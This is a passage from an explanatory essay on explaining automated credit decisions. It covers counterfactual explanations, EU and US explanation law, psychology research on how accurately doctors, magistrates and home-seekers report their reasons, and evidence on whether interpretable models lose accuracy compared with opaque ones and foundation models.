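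Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers can't yet rely on counterfactuals for complex data such as photographs. Software can filter out unrealistic counterfactuals, but the model remains just as sensitive to the changes they describe. A lender that shows applicants only the realistic ones may be hiding a defect in its model that the unrealistic ones would have revealed.

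Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change the model instead of the explanation. During training, their software repeatedly searches for counterfactuals. It penalises the model when finished counterfactuals look unlike real examples of the desired class. It also uses those from partway through the search as adversarial examples and trains the model to resist them. Developers can mark inputs such as age as unchangeable, which makes the model rely on them less.

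This method reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90%. When some inputs couldn't change, the changes needed in the others to reach a different decision were 19% smaller on average. The models also resisted adversarial examples better. But the method protects inputs one at a time, so a model with age protected could still respond to education, which is correlated with age. A bank that has bought a finished model can't use the method, although such banks are among those that most need explanations after the fact.

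### Requirements that can't all hold

Some requirements conflict however good the software is. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine formal requirements, or axioms, and prove which of them a single method can satisfy. Four of the axioms are enough to show the main conflicts:

- Success: every decision gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that the person doesn't already have.
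- Weak validity: giving this person the new values, with everything else unchanged, alters the decision.
- Strong validity: nobody with the new values gets the original decision, whatever their other facts are.

For the refused applicant, "high income" meets both standards of validity, since the lender approves every high earner. "Low debt" meets only the weak one, because the lender refuses people with ordinary income, low debt and missed payments. Amgoud and Cooper call the first kind of counterfactual "sceptical" and the second "credulous".

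They prove that no method can satisfy success, novelty and strong validity together. The lender's rule shows why. The approved applicant with ordinary income, low debt and no missed payments might ask what would have led to a refusal. High debt would, and so would missed payments, but neither guarantees a refusal, because high earners get the loan even with both. The only other new value is high income, which guarantees approval. A method limited to changes that guarantee a refusal therefore could not give this applicant an explanation.

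Another conflict arises when everyone who got the same decision must get the same explanation. "High income" works for all three refused profiles. But if an explanation can list only values that the applicant does not already have, no single explanation works for all five approved profiles, because every value in the table, including ordinary income, high debt and missed payments, already belongs to at least one of them.

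Amgoud and Cooper identify seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy together. They also prove that each other combination is satisfied by some method, except those ruled out because one axiom implies another. The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing software produces the credulous type. The advantage of this type is that an answer always exists if the software may change any input, but there may be none if facts such as age must stay fixed.

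Another of their theorems shows that any method satisfying success, novelty and weak validity is equivalent to ranking the possible answers and reporting those at the top. Unless the method reports every valid answer, someone has to decide what makes one answer better than another. A regulator could make that choice instead of the lender.

Amgoud and Cooper suggest that explanations naming the part of a person's profile that has to change may serve people better. They base this on earlier findings that people like short explanations. For the lender's refusals, the most general such explanation is "ordinary income", since nobody without it is refused. The theorems concern a fixed model and don't cover retraining or how hard a change would be to make.

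### What lenders must tell applicants

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them worked and of its result. The right's main purpose is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons.

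The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. For credit profiling, the judges said that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have led to a different result. This allows counterfactuals but doesn't require them. A single counterfactual probably wouldn't be enough, because a refused applicant who hears only "if your debt had been low" doesn't learn that the lender also used income and payment records.

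Dun & Bradstreet said that the favourable score it showed the customer came from giving certain data about her equal weight. The judgment requires the company to explain how it obtained the result it actually used. Telling her what would have changed the favourable score would not help her. Trade secrecy can limit what she sees, but according to the CJEU press release, national law may not exclude access to such information as a general rule, which Austrian law had done.

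US law instead requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy". The official interpretation suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants.

An example is the points card described earlier, which gives 2 points for high income and 1 each for low debt and no missed payments. If the eight profiles are equally common, people who pass with exactly 2 points average 1 point for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.5 for payments. The refused applicant has 0, 0 and 1. That is 1 point below average for income, 0.5 below for debt and 0.5 above for payments, so the notice would list income and then debt. The averages for all applicants happen to be the same, so using them would give the same answer.

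Barocas and colleagues observe that neither method takes into account what would have changed the decision. A principal reason is what counted most against an applicant, even if they could never change it, whereas a counterfactual describes an easy way to pass. An applicant may want the principal reason to help judge whether the refusal was fair, and the counterfactual to help with the next application. The notice also need not say how a factor counted, so an applicant who is told "length of employment" can't tell from this whether they had stayed in a job too briefly or too long.

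The duty to give reasons remains in force in late 2026, although the surrounding rules have weakened. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including its guidance on complex algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). A new version of Regulation B, the rule that contains the notice requirement, took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and ends the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its results.

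Without the effects test, an applicant who suspects discrimination will depend more on evidence that the lender treated them differently because of a characteristic such as race. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race can provide some of that evidence, but a lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose has little reason to disclose that one.

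## How accurately people report the reasons for their own choices

Zerilli and colleagues argue for holding people and models to a single standard. In doing so, they assume that a loan officer who is asked why they refused an applicant will often misdescribe how they made the decision. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, and their results vary considerably with who is choosing and what they are choosing.

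### Identical stockings and swapped photographs

In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Dean's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* puts the preference for the right-most pair at about four to one. People said they had chosen based on the quality of the stockings. They didn't mention position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, they denied that it had affected their choice.

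*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) concluded from this and similar experiments that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On this view, people explain their choices by applying common theories about behaviour, such as the idea that shoppers look for quality, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. The paper also reported that outside observers explained the choices about as well as the people who had made them.

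Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later ran experiments on what they call "choice blindness". A participant chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Most people missed the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

Both experiments have weaknesses. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a fair test must ask about whatever directly triggered the choice, and the stocking experiment didn't. People usually look along a row from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the new pair when it seems no worse, they will always choose the last of several identical pairs. Position would then affect only the order of the comparisons, so someone who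 says "quality" would be correctly reporting what they compared. Similarly, a person who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to report.

This defence supports people's self-knowledge more than the transparency of their decisions. Suppose a loan officer approves each file that seems no worse than the one before. Telling a rejected applicant "Your file looked weak" would be a sincere and accurate report of what the officer thought. But the officer would have approved the same file if it had followed a weaker one, and the applicant wouldn't learn this from the answer.

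The photograph experiments are limited in a different way, because participants had to explain a choice they hadn't made, so any reason they gave for it was bound to be false. The results show that people can give a convincing reason without noticing that it is false, but not how often they do so for their real choices. The trick also needs a fairly weak preference. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) acknowledge in *Preference Change Through Choice* that psychological trickery could not change a very strong one.

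Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people did predict their own responses better than observers could. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept their criticism of how researchers measure awareness but think they understate the evidence for such influences.

### Estimating the weights behind a professional's decisions

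A choice between identical stockings reveals little about how a doctor or judge weighs evidence. To study professionals, psychologists use judgement analysis, which has four steps:

1. Write several dozen cases that differ in their facts.
2. Have the professional decide every case.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce those decisions.
4. Ask the professional how much each fact counted, and compare the answers with the estimated weights.

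For a loan officer, the usual formula would be

decision = constant + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × missed payments

Each w is an attribute weight, which measures how much a fact counts across many decisions. The facts have to vary separately, because if every high earner in the files also had low debt, nobody could tell whether income or debt had influenced the officer's decisions.

*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018) applied the first three steps to 28 Irish general practitioners (GPs). Each GP rated 34 versions of the same imaginary patient with back pain, which differed only in five facts. In judging how serious the case was, one GP gave current pain 98% of the total weight, while another gave it 3% and gave the patient's mobility 90%. Dwyer and colleagues didn't ask the GPs to estimate their own weights, so the study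 can't show whether these two knew how differently they were judging.

The comparison in the fourth step can also mislead when the person's report is accurate. An officer who applied the lender's three-fact rule perfectly might correctly say, "I ignore debt and missed payments when income is high", but the formula cannot represent such a rule. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues more generally that a mismatch need not mean poor self-knowledge, since the statistics or the way researchers asked the question may be at fault.

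### Doctors who named more facts than they used

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) studied 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England. Each GP read 130 imaginary cases, each containing 13 facts, and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Straight afterwards, an interviewer asked how much each fact had counted, from 0 to 10, and whether it had made them more or less likely to prescribe.

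| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose estimated weight was clearly positive (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, but not reliably right when they said they had used one. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors are medically relevant, but that weighing so many at once by intuition is too hard.

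The table exaggerates the gap a little, because a doctor might have given family history a weight too small to reach the statistical threshold for "clearly positive". But the doctors' ratings were far too high even allowing for that. Their median rating was 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol, while the average estimated weights were 0.06 and 0.38.

Doctors may misreport what influenced their decisions because they confuse reading a fact with using it. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found that GPs' stated weights reflected the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. Harries also tested whether the linear formula used to model those decisions had created the mismatch, and rejected that explanation. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 GPs tried to pick out their own policy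 from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They recognised the weights they had stated no better than the weights researchers had estimated from their decisions.

### Magistrates' bail decisions

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions, or keep the defendant in custody. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) gave 81 magistrates imaginary cases with nine facts each, including the offence, the defendant's gender and previous convictions, and the prosecution's request. The magistrates then ranked the nine facts by importance.

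Dhami described each magistrate's decisions with a short checklist instead of a weighted sum. The checklist goes through the facts one at a time and predicts conditions or custody as soon as one points towards restricting the defendant. If none does, it predicts unconditional bail. For 61 magistrates, the best checklist contained a single fact, but only 13 of them had ranked that fact first, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across all the magistrates, the correlation between the stated ranking and the estimated one averaged 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Magistrates tended to give high ranks to the facts mentioned in bail law and low ranks to others that some of them had apparently used.

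The estimates behind these results are weak. Dhami fitted each checklist to only 27 cases, and on new cases it predicted about 65% of a magistrate's decisions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A weighted sum fitted the original cases almost as well. Some checklists therefore probably contain the wrong fact, which would make even a magistrate who reported their reasons accurately look mistaken. Seven of the cases also appeared twice, and 52 of the 81 magistrates decided at least one of them differently the second time, so no fixed rule can fully describe their decisions.

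In Dhami's study of real bail hearings, observers recorded 342 decisions in two courts. Dhami used some of the hearings to build a checklist of three facts for each court, and the checklists predicted more than 90% of the decisions in the remaining hearings. The first court's checklist predicted that magistrates would restrict the defendant if the prosecution had asked for it, if the previous court had done so, or if the police had. About half of the magistrates in the two courts returned a questionnaire about what mattered to them. Nobody named the police's decision, although it was on both checklists, and only two magistrates from the first court named the prosecution's request.

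This doesn't prove that the magistrates simply followed the police and prosecution, since all of them respond to some of the same facts, such as previous convictions. The magistrates also decided as a group but answered the questionnaire individually. But they gave reasons in open court in about 20% of cases in one court and 13% in the other, so most cases had no stated reasons to compare with the real ones.

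### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results from five studies with 1,144 participants from across the United States. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

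Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, treating all the attributes they considered as equally important, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights and methods that best fitted each person's choices. Only 40% of the participants added up graded weights, although earlier researchers had often assumed that everyone does.

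| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who correctly reported their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Those who relied on more than one attribute still scored well.

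People knew much less about their method of choosing. More than half got some part of it wrong, though they did better than the one in six expected from random guessing. A loan officer with similar self-knowledge could tell a refused applicant that income and debt had mattered, but be wrong about whether improving one of them would have been enough.

To test whether people had only worked out their weights from their own behaviour, Morris and colleagues recruited observers for the remaining two studies. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants received no such bonus, but their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to name the right method. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves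 no better than observers can. It doesn't prove direct introspection, because participants may have drawn on memories that the observers lacked, but a refused applicant needs the officer's answer to be accurate however the officer arrived at it.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the method, 36% correct, was almost exactly right.

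Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from near-perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An officer's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore a poor reason to believe their explanation.

### Why home-seekers did better than magistrates

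The delay between deciding and reporting can't explain most of the difference. Soon after deciding, the doctors and the magistrates who judged imaginary cases reported how much weight they had given each factor, just as the home-seekers did. Only the magistrates in real courts answered a questionnaire later.

The number of facts probably matters more. Dhami cites an earlier experiment in which stated and estimated weights agreed more closely when people had three facts to consider than when they had seven. The doctors had 13. But the magistrates and the home-seekers both had nine, and many in each group seemed to rely on only one. Most of those home-seekers could name the fact they relied on, while most of the magistrates couldn't.

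Some of that contrast may come from measurement. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to estimate nine weights accurately. Dhami had 27 cases for the same number of facts. Errors in the estimated weights make people's reports look less accurate than they are.

Professional training may also mislead people about their own decisions. Unlike people choosing a home, doctors and magistrates have formal guidance on what should count. Doctors learn a list of risk factors and magistrates work under a bail law, so both can easily report the policy they ought to follow instead of the one they use. Harries found support for this among GPs, whose stated weights seemed to reflect both an ideal model and their experience of making the decisions.

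Some people may also know their reasons and prefer to hide them. While Dhami was designing the research, the chairman of one group of magistrates wrote to object to the inclusion of race. In the study, only five of the 81 magistrates seemed to use race, and four of those were harsher towards white defendants. Dhami suspects that magistrates guessed the study's aim and deliberately avoided using race. Dhami therefore treats a stated policy as what a magistrate is willing and able to say publicly, not as a measure of self-knowledge. Concealment is a less convincing explanation for the doctors, because nineteen openly said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and some asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves.

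None of these studies varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so the relative importance of the conditions is uncertain. A loan officer has something in common with both groups. The facts in a loan file are few and clearly laid out, as they were for the home-seekers. But the lender's policy specifies which facts should count, and an officer who dislikes an applicant has good reason not to say so.

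### The illusion of understanding other people

People also overestimate how well they understand others' decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Online participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. They rated how well they understood how the expert or algorithm would decide. In all three situations, participants rated their understanding of the human higher.

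Other participants first had to explain how the expert or algorithm would reach the decision. This exercise often makes people notice gaps in their knowledge, and it lowered their ratings for both. The ratings for human experts fell more, and in some cases the difference between human and algorithm disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the expert does the same. Two further experiments support this. When participants heard that even non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they became less confident that they understood the radiologist, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm did not change their confidence that they understood it.

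These experiments measured how well people thought they understood a decision, not whether they could predict one. Human decisions might still be easier to understand, but by less than people believe. The home and film studies partly tested observers' actual understanding. The observers watched 100 choices, whereas a refused applicant usually sees only one decision. They also had money at stake, and the weights they stated had an average correlation with the estimated weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

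### Missing tests on real decisions

The strongest evidence that people know the reasons for their choices comes from members of the public, who had no reason to hide their taste in homes. The evidence about doctors and magistrates is more than 20 years old, and none of these studies tested loan officers. It is therefore not safe to assume that a correlation of 0.80 would hold in a bank or a court.

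Imaginary cases are a particular problem. Dhami and Belton (2017), in *On getting inside the judge's mind*, note that critics can dismiss research on judges because it often leaves out real cases, or because it pools many judges and so can't show how any one of them thinks. In the earlier thesis, Dhami describes a review of 143 judgement-analysis studies. Only about a third used real cases, and few of those chose them at random.

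In real cases, the facts tend to occur together, which makes it hard to estimate how much weight each one carried in the decision. Some facts are also missing. In one of the courts that Dhami observed, the magistrates had no information about previous convictions in 136 of 183 hearings.

A study of bank loan officers could avoid some of these problems because a bank's files record the same facts about every applicant. From several hundred past decisions, researchers could estimate how much weight an officer gives each fact, then check the estimates by having the officer judge altered copies of old files, much as others have since done with language models. They could also ask for the officer's reasons right after each decision and test whether those reasons match the estimated weights any better than guesses by colleagues who had read the same files. Promising confidentiality to only some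 officers would help separate those who don't know their reasons from those who would rather not give them.

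## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complicated models. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". In the same paper, he observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma, because if many good models exist, some of them are probably simple.

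### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that is nearly as good as the best one. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, define it as all models f for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts, and ε is a small margin that the user chooses.

The set tends to be large when the data are noisy, that is, when the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one later falls ill. In the loan example, three yes-or-no facts allow 256 possible rules, since a rule can approve or refuse each of the eight profiles. Suppose the profiles are equally common and the margin is two percentage points of error. If everyone the lender's rule approves would repay and everyone else would default, the set contains only the lender's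 rule, because changing the decision on any profile adds 12.5 points of error.

Now suppose high earners repay 90% of the time, people with ordinary income, low debt and no missed payments repay 52% of the time, and everyone else repays 48% of the time. The lender's rule is still the best possible, but it is wrong about 29% of applicants. Changing the decision on one of the four ordinary-income profiles raises the error rate by only half a percentage point. Sixteen rules are now within two points of the best, and one of them, "approve if income is high", uses a single fact. In a sample of 1,000 past loans, this shorter rule would look more accurate than the lender's rule about a third of the time.

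Rudin makes the argument more generally. If a Rashomon set is large enough to include everything close to some complicated model, it probably includes a simpler model too, much as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. Noise also makes complicated models perform worse on new data, which leads analysts to use simpler kinds of model. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate the complicated ones. Even then, the simple model may be worse than the best by up to ε, so a lender still has to decide whether a difference of that size matters.

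What counts as simple also matters. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a dilemma because he had in mind linear models and trees built one question at a time. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending rises or falls steadily with age, whereas in an additive model it can fall and then level off.

Until recently, a lender could rarely list a whole Rashomon set. With only 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth four. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, PRAXIS, that finds nearly all the good ones. It scores each tree by its mistakes plus a penalty for every leaf, and is meant to keep all trees within, say, 3% of the best score. For each question it could add to a tree, PRAXIS fills in the rest with a fast, rough method, and drops the question if the resulting tree scores too badly. It can therefore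 miss a good tree when the rough method fills in the rest poorly.

On credit data with 30,000 cases and 225 yes-or-no facts, PRAXIS found every tree in the set in 26 seconds, while an exact method took 18 hours. It found more than 98% of the trees on average on every dataset where Heile and colleagues could check it against the exact answer. A lender can search the resulting list for a tree that treats groups more equally or uses only facts the lender is willing to defend.

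### Credit scorecards and larger benchmarks

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), offered a counterexample in a comment on Breiman's paper. His models that used between 27 and 36 facts about each borrower all performed equally well on test data. He tried many adjustments to capture facts that matter in combination, but none improved on a single additive scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and cites later experiments on newer FICO data that also found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

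People can read a scorecard with about 30 facts one fact at a time, but few could hold all of it in mind. Hoadley's result therefore supports additive models more than it supports six-item scorecards.

Rudin had a similar experience when her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. Benchmarks can't measure this benefit because they test every method on the same fixed data.

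INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) supports part of Rudin's case with a broader comparison. It reports tests on nearly 100 datasets, and in 70% of them a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. In the other 30%, the switch would reduce accuracy, and a lender would need to know by how much.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, such as a price, the methods formed a clear ranking. Explainable boosting machines, the additive models described earlier, came first, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and one simple method did badly, but the rest were hard to rank. The characteristics of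 a yes-or-no dataset, such as its size, barely helped predict which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

Billa and colleagues found that carefully optimised trees were about as accurate as ordinary ones, with ordinary trees slightly ahead. This result is less favourable to Rudin's view that optimised trees predict much better. The optimised trees were much smaller, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, so it shows which interpretable model to try first but doesn't measure how much accuracy a lender gives up by choosing one.

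### Models pretrained on artificial tables

Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complicated neural networks had made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, are now a serious counterexample. A lender can give such a network data on past loans and a new applicant, and the network predicts the outcome without further training.

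*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. The most accurate was a foundation model called TabPFN-3. It beat CatBoost, the strongest method that combines many decision trees, on 13 of the 14 datasets, and logistic regression on all of them. In the table, the AUC again measures how well each model ranks borrowers by risk. The last two rows are derived from other averages in the study.

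| | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Correct classifications per 1,000 borrowers | 727 | 713 | 667 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged, per 1,000 good borrowers | 291 | 305 | 367 |
| Defaulters missed, per 1,000 defaulters | 325 | 345 | 352 |

Logistic regression therefore made about 60 more mistakes per thousand borrowers than TabPFN-3, while CatBoost made 14 more. Much of the harm from using the simpler model would fall on good borrowers, since it wrongly flags 76 more of every thousand good borrowers as risky. These figures depend on each model's threshold for calling a borrower risky, and Baesens and colleagues chose thresholds that give weight to catching defaulters. On average about 22% of borrowers defaulted, so a lender that approved everyone would be right about 78% of the time, more often than any of the three models.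 A lender with different costs would set a different threshold and see a different gap between the models.

The gap of 60 probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The study didn't include explainable boosting machines, optimised scorecards or any other modern additive model, and Rudin herself considers linear models too simple for many problems. On the census records, an explainable boosting machine matched a leading opaque method. If additive models also matched CatBoost on loans, they would trail TabPFN-3 by about 14 decisions per thousand. On another dataset mentioned earlier, however, an additive model's AUC was 0.017 below an opaque model's, slightly more than the difference between CatBoost and TabPFN-3 on the loans.

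TabPFN-3's advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With samples of 750 loans, its AUC was 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With samples of 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, logistic regression slightly outperformed CatBoost, but TabPFN-3 stayed well ahead of both.

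This pattern suggests a limit to Rudin's argument. Scarce, noisy data can't support a complicated model that learns from those data alone, which would explain why CatBoost gained so little over logistic regression. A foundation model also draws on patterns from its earlier training. Baesens and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established why the method works.

The earlier training also creates a new transparency problem. If TabPFN-3 predicts a higher risk of default for applicants with high debt, the lender needs to know whether data on its own borrowers support that pattern or the model learned it from artificial tables. The model also predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, whereas the average error of logistic regression was close to zero. This matters little for ranking applicants, but a bank that used the raw predictions to decide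 how much money to set aside for losses would set aside too little. Standard corrections exist for such errors.

For tables of meaningful facts with uncertain outcomes, the evidence is strong enough to reject the general claim that an accurate model must be opaque. None of these studies directly compared the best readable models with the newest foundation models, so how far the readable ones trail is still unknown. The size of that gap matters for Rudin's proposal to forbid opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well, because a regulator would have to decide whether a difference of 14 mistakes per thousand counts as equal.

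### Predictions as averages of past cases

Another option is to make the foundation model itself more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of one such model, TabICL, with a weighted average:

predicted risk = Σ (weight of past case × outcome of past case)

The new design, KernelICL, gives each past case a weight. The weights add up to 1, and cases that the network treats as more similar to the new one get more weight. If past applicants who defaulted have 70% of the weight for a new applicant, the predicted risk of default is 70%. KernelICL was about 82.9% accurate across 55 datasets, compared with 83.3% for TabICL in its usual form, a loss of four or five correct decisions per thousand.

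The average is easy to calculate but hard to inspect, because it includes so many cases. In the most accurate versions, the weight was spread as widely as if 12% to 29% of the training cases had counted equally. For a lender with 10,000 past loans, each decision would draw on the equivalent of at least 1,200 loans. Limiting KernelICL to the five most similar cases makes the list short enough to inspect but lowers accuracy to 81.3%, about 20 fewer correct decisions per thousand than TabICL.

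Even a list of five doesn't explain what made those cases similar, because a large neural network still calculates the similarity. In a test on diabetes records, Miftachov and colleagues needed a separate analysis to find that the chosen patients resembled the new patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, which are medically sensible criteria. A refused applicant who learned that four of the five most similar borrowers had defaulted still wouldn't know whether the network had matched them on income or debt. KernelICL's last step is therefore readable, but the model as a whole isn't interpretable.

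GAMformer, another foundation model, produces an additive model, so people can inspect the finished rule even though they can't follow how the network arrived at it. Baesens and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

### Images and text

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. Recognizing a chair in a picture is not a noisy problem, because the same picture always has the same right answer, so a good enough model could be right almost every time. Very large neural networks perform best on such tasks in vision and language, and her argument gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them.

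Concept-based models lose less accuracy when people can name the concepts that matter. Of those described earlier, the model that sorted news articles lost almost no accuracy, while the bird classifier limited to 22 concepts lost a great deal.

Outcomes can also be uncertain when the data are pictures or text, as when a lender uses an applicant's letter to predict default. Once someone has reduced the letter to a few facts, as reviewers did with EEG recordings for the seizure card, the noise argument may apply to predicting default from those facts.

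### Equally accurate models that disagree

Having many good models also creates a difficulty, because equally accurate models can treat the same person differently. In the noisy version of the loan example, the three rules below each misclassify 29.5% of applicants, half a percentage point more than the best possible rule. But they do not all give the same result for the applicant with ordinary income, high debt and no missed payments.

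| Rule | Decision | Single change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | Refuse | High income |
| Approve if income is high or debt is low | Refuse | High income or low debt |
| Approve if income is high or there are no missed payments | Approve | Missed payments |

Under the first rule, paying off the debt would not help the applicant. Under the second, it would lead to approval, and under the third, the applicant already has the loan. A lender could give a completely faithful explanation of any of these decisions, and the applicant could still reasonably ask why it used that rule instead of another.

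The same difficulty arises with real data. Ewald and colleagues extended Rashomon sets to cover several kinds of model and found that an input's importance could vary substantially from one kind to another. They question the common practice of drawing conclusions about data from a single kind of model. On customer churn records, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that scored better than the best tree from an earlier approximate method.

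Accuracy can't justify the choice between models that are equally accurate, so the lender needs some other reason. It might prefer the model that treats groups most equally, or the one that gives applicants the most achievable route to approval. Without such a reason, a refusal may depend on chance, such as which model the software found first. A lender could also abuse the choice by searching these models for one that refuses the people it wants to refuse, then defending that model as accurate.

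A regulator could guard against both by asking what share of the near-best models would have approved an applicant. PRAXIS makes this practical for small decision trees, though not for large neural networks. Applicants have a weaker complaint if almost every near-best tree rejects them than if half would approve them. Human decision-makers vary too, as the Irish GPs did in how much weight they gave to the same symptom. But a lender could check an applicant against every tree on its list, while a patient can consult only one or two other doctors.

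## How faithful an explanation of an opaque model can be

Some lenders will keep an opaque model because it makes a few more correct decisions per thousand. They have to explain its decisions afterwards, and applicants and regulators need to know how far to trust the explanations. Since 2022, researchers have proved several limits on what such explanations can achieve, but each limit applies only to explanations that fit the proof's assumptions.

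### Short accounts of complicated behaviour

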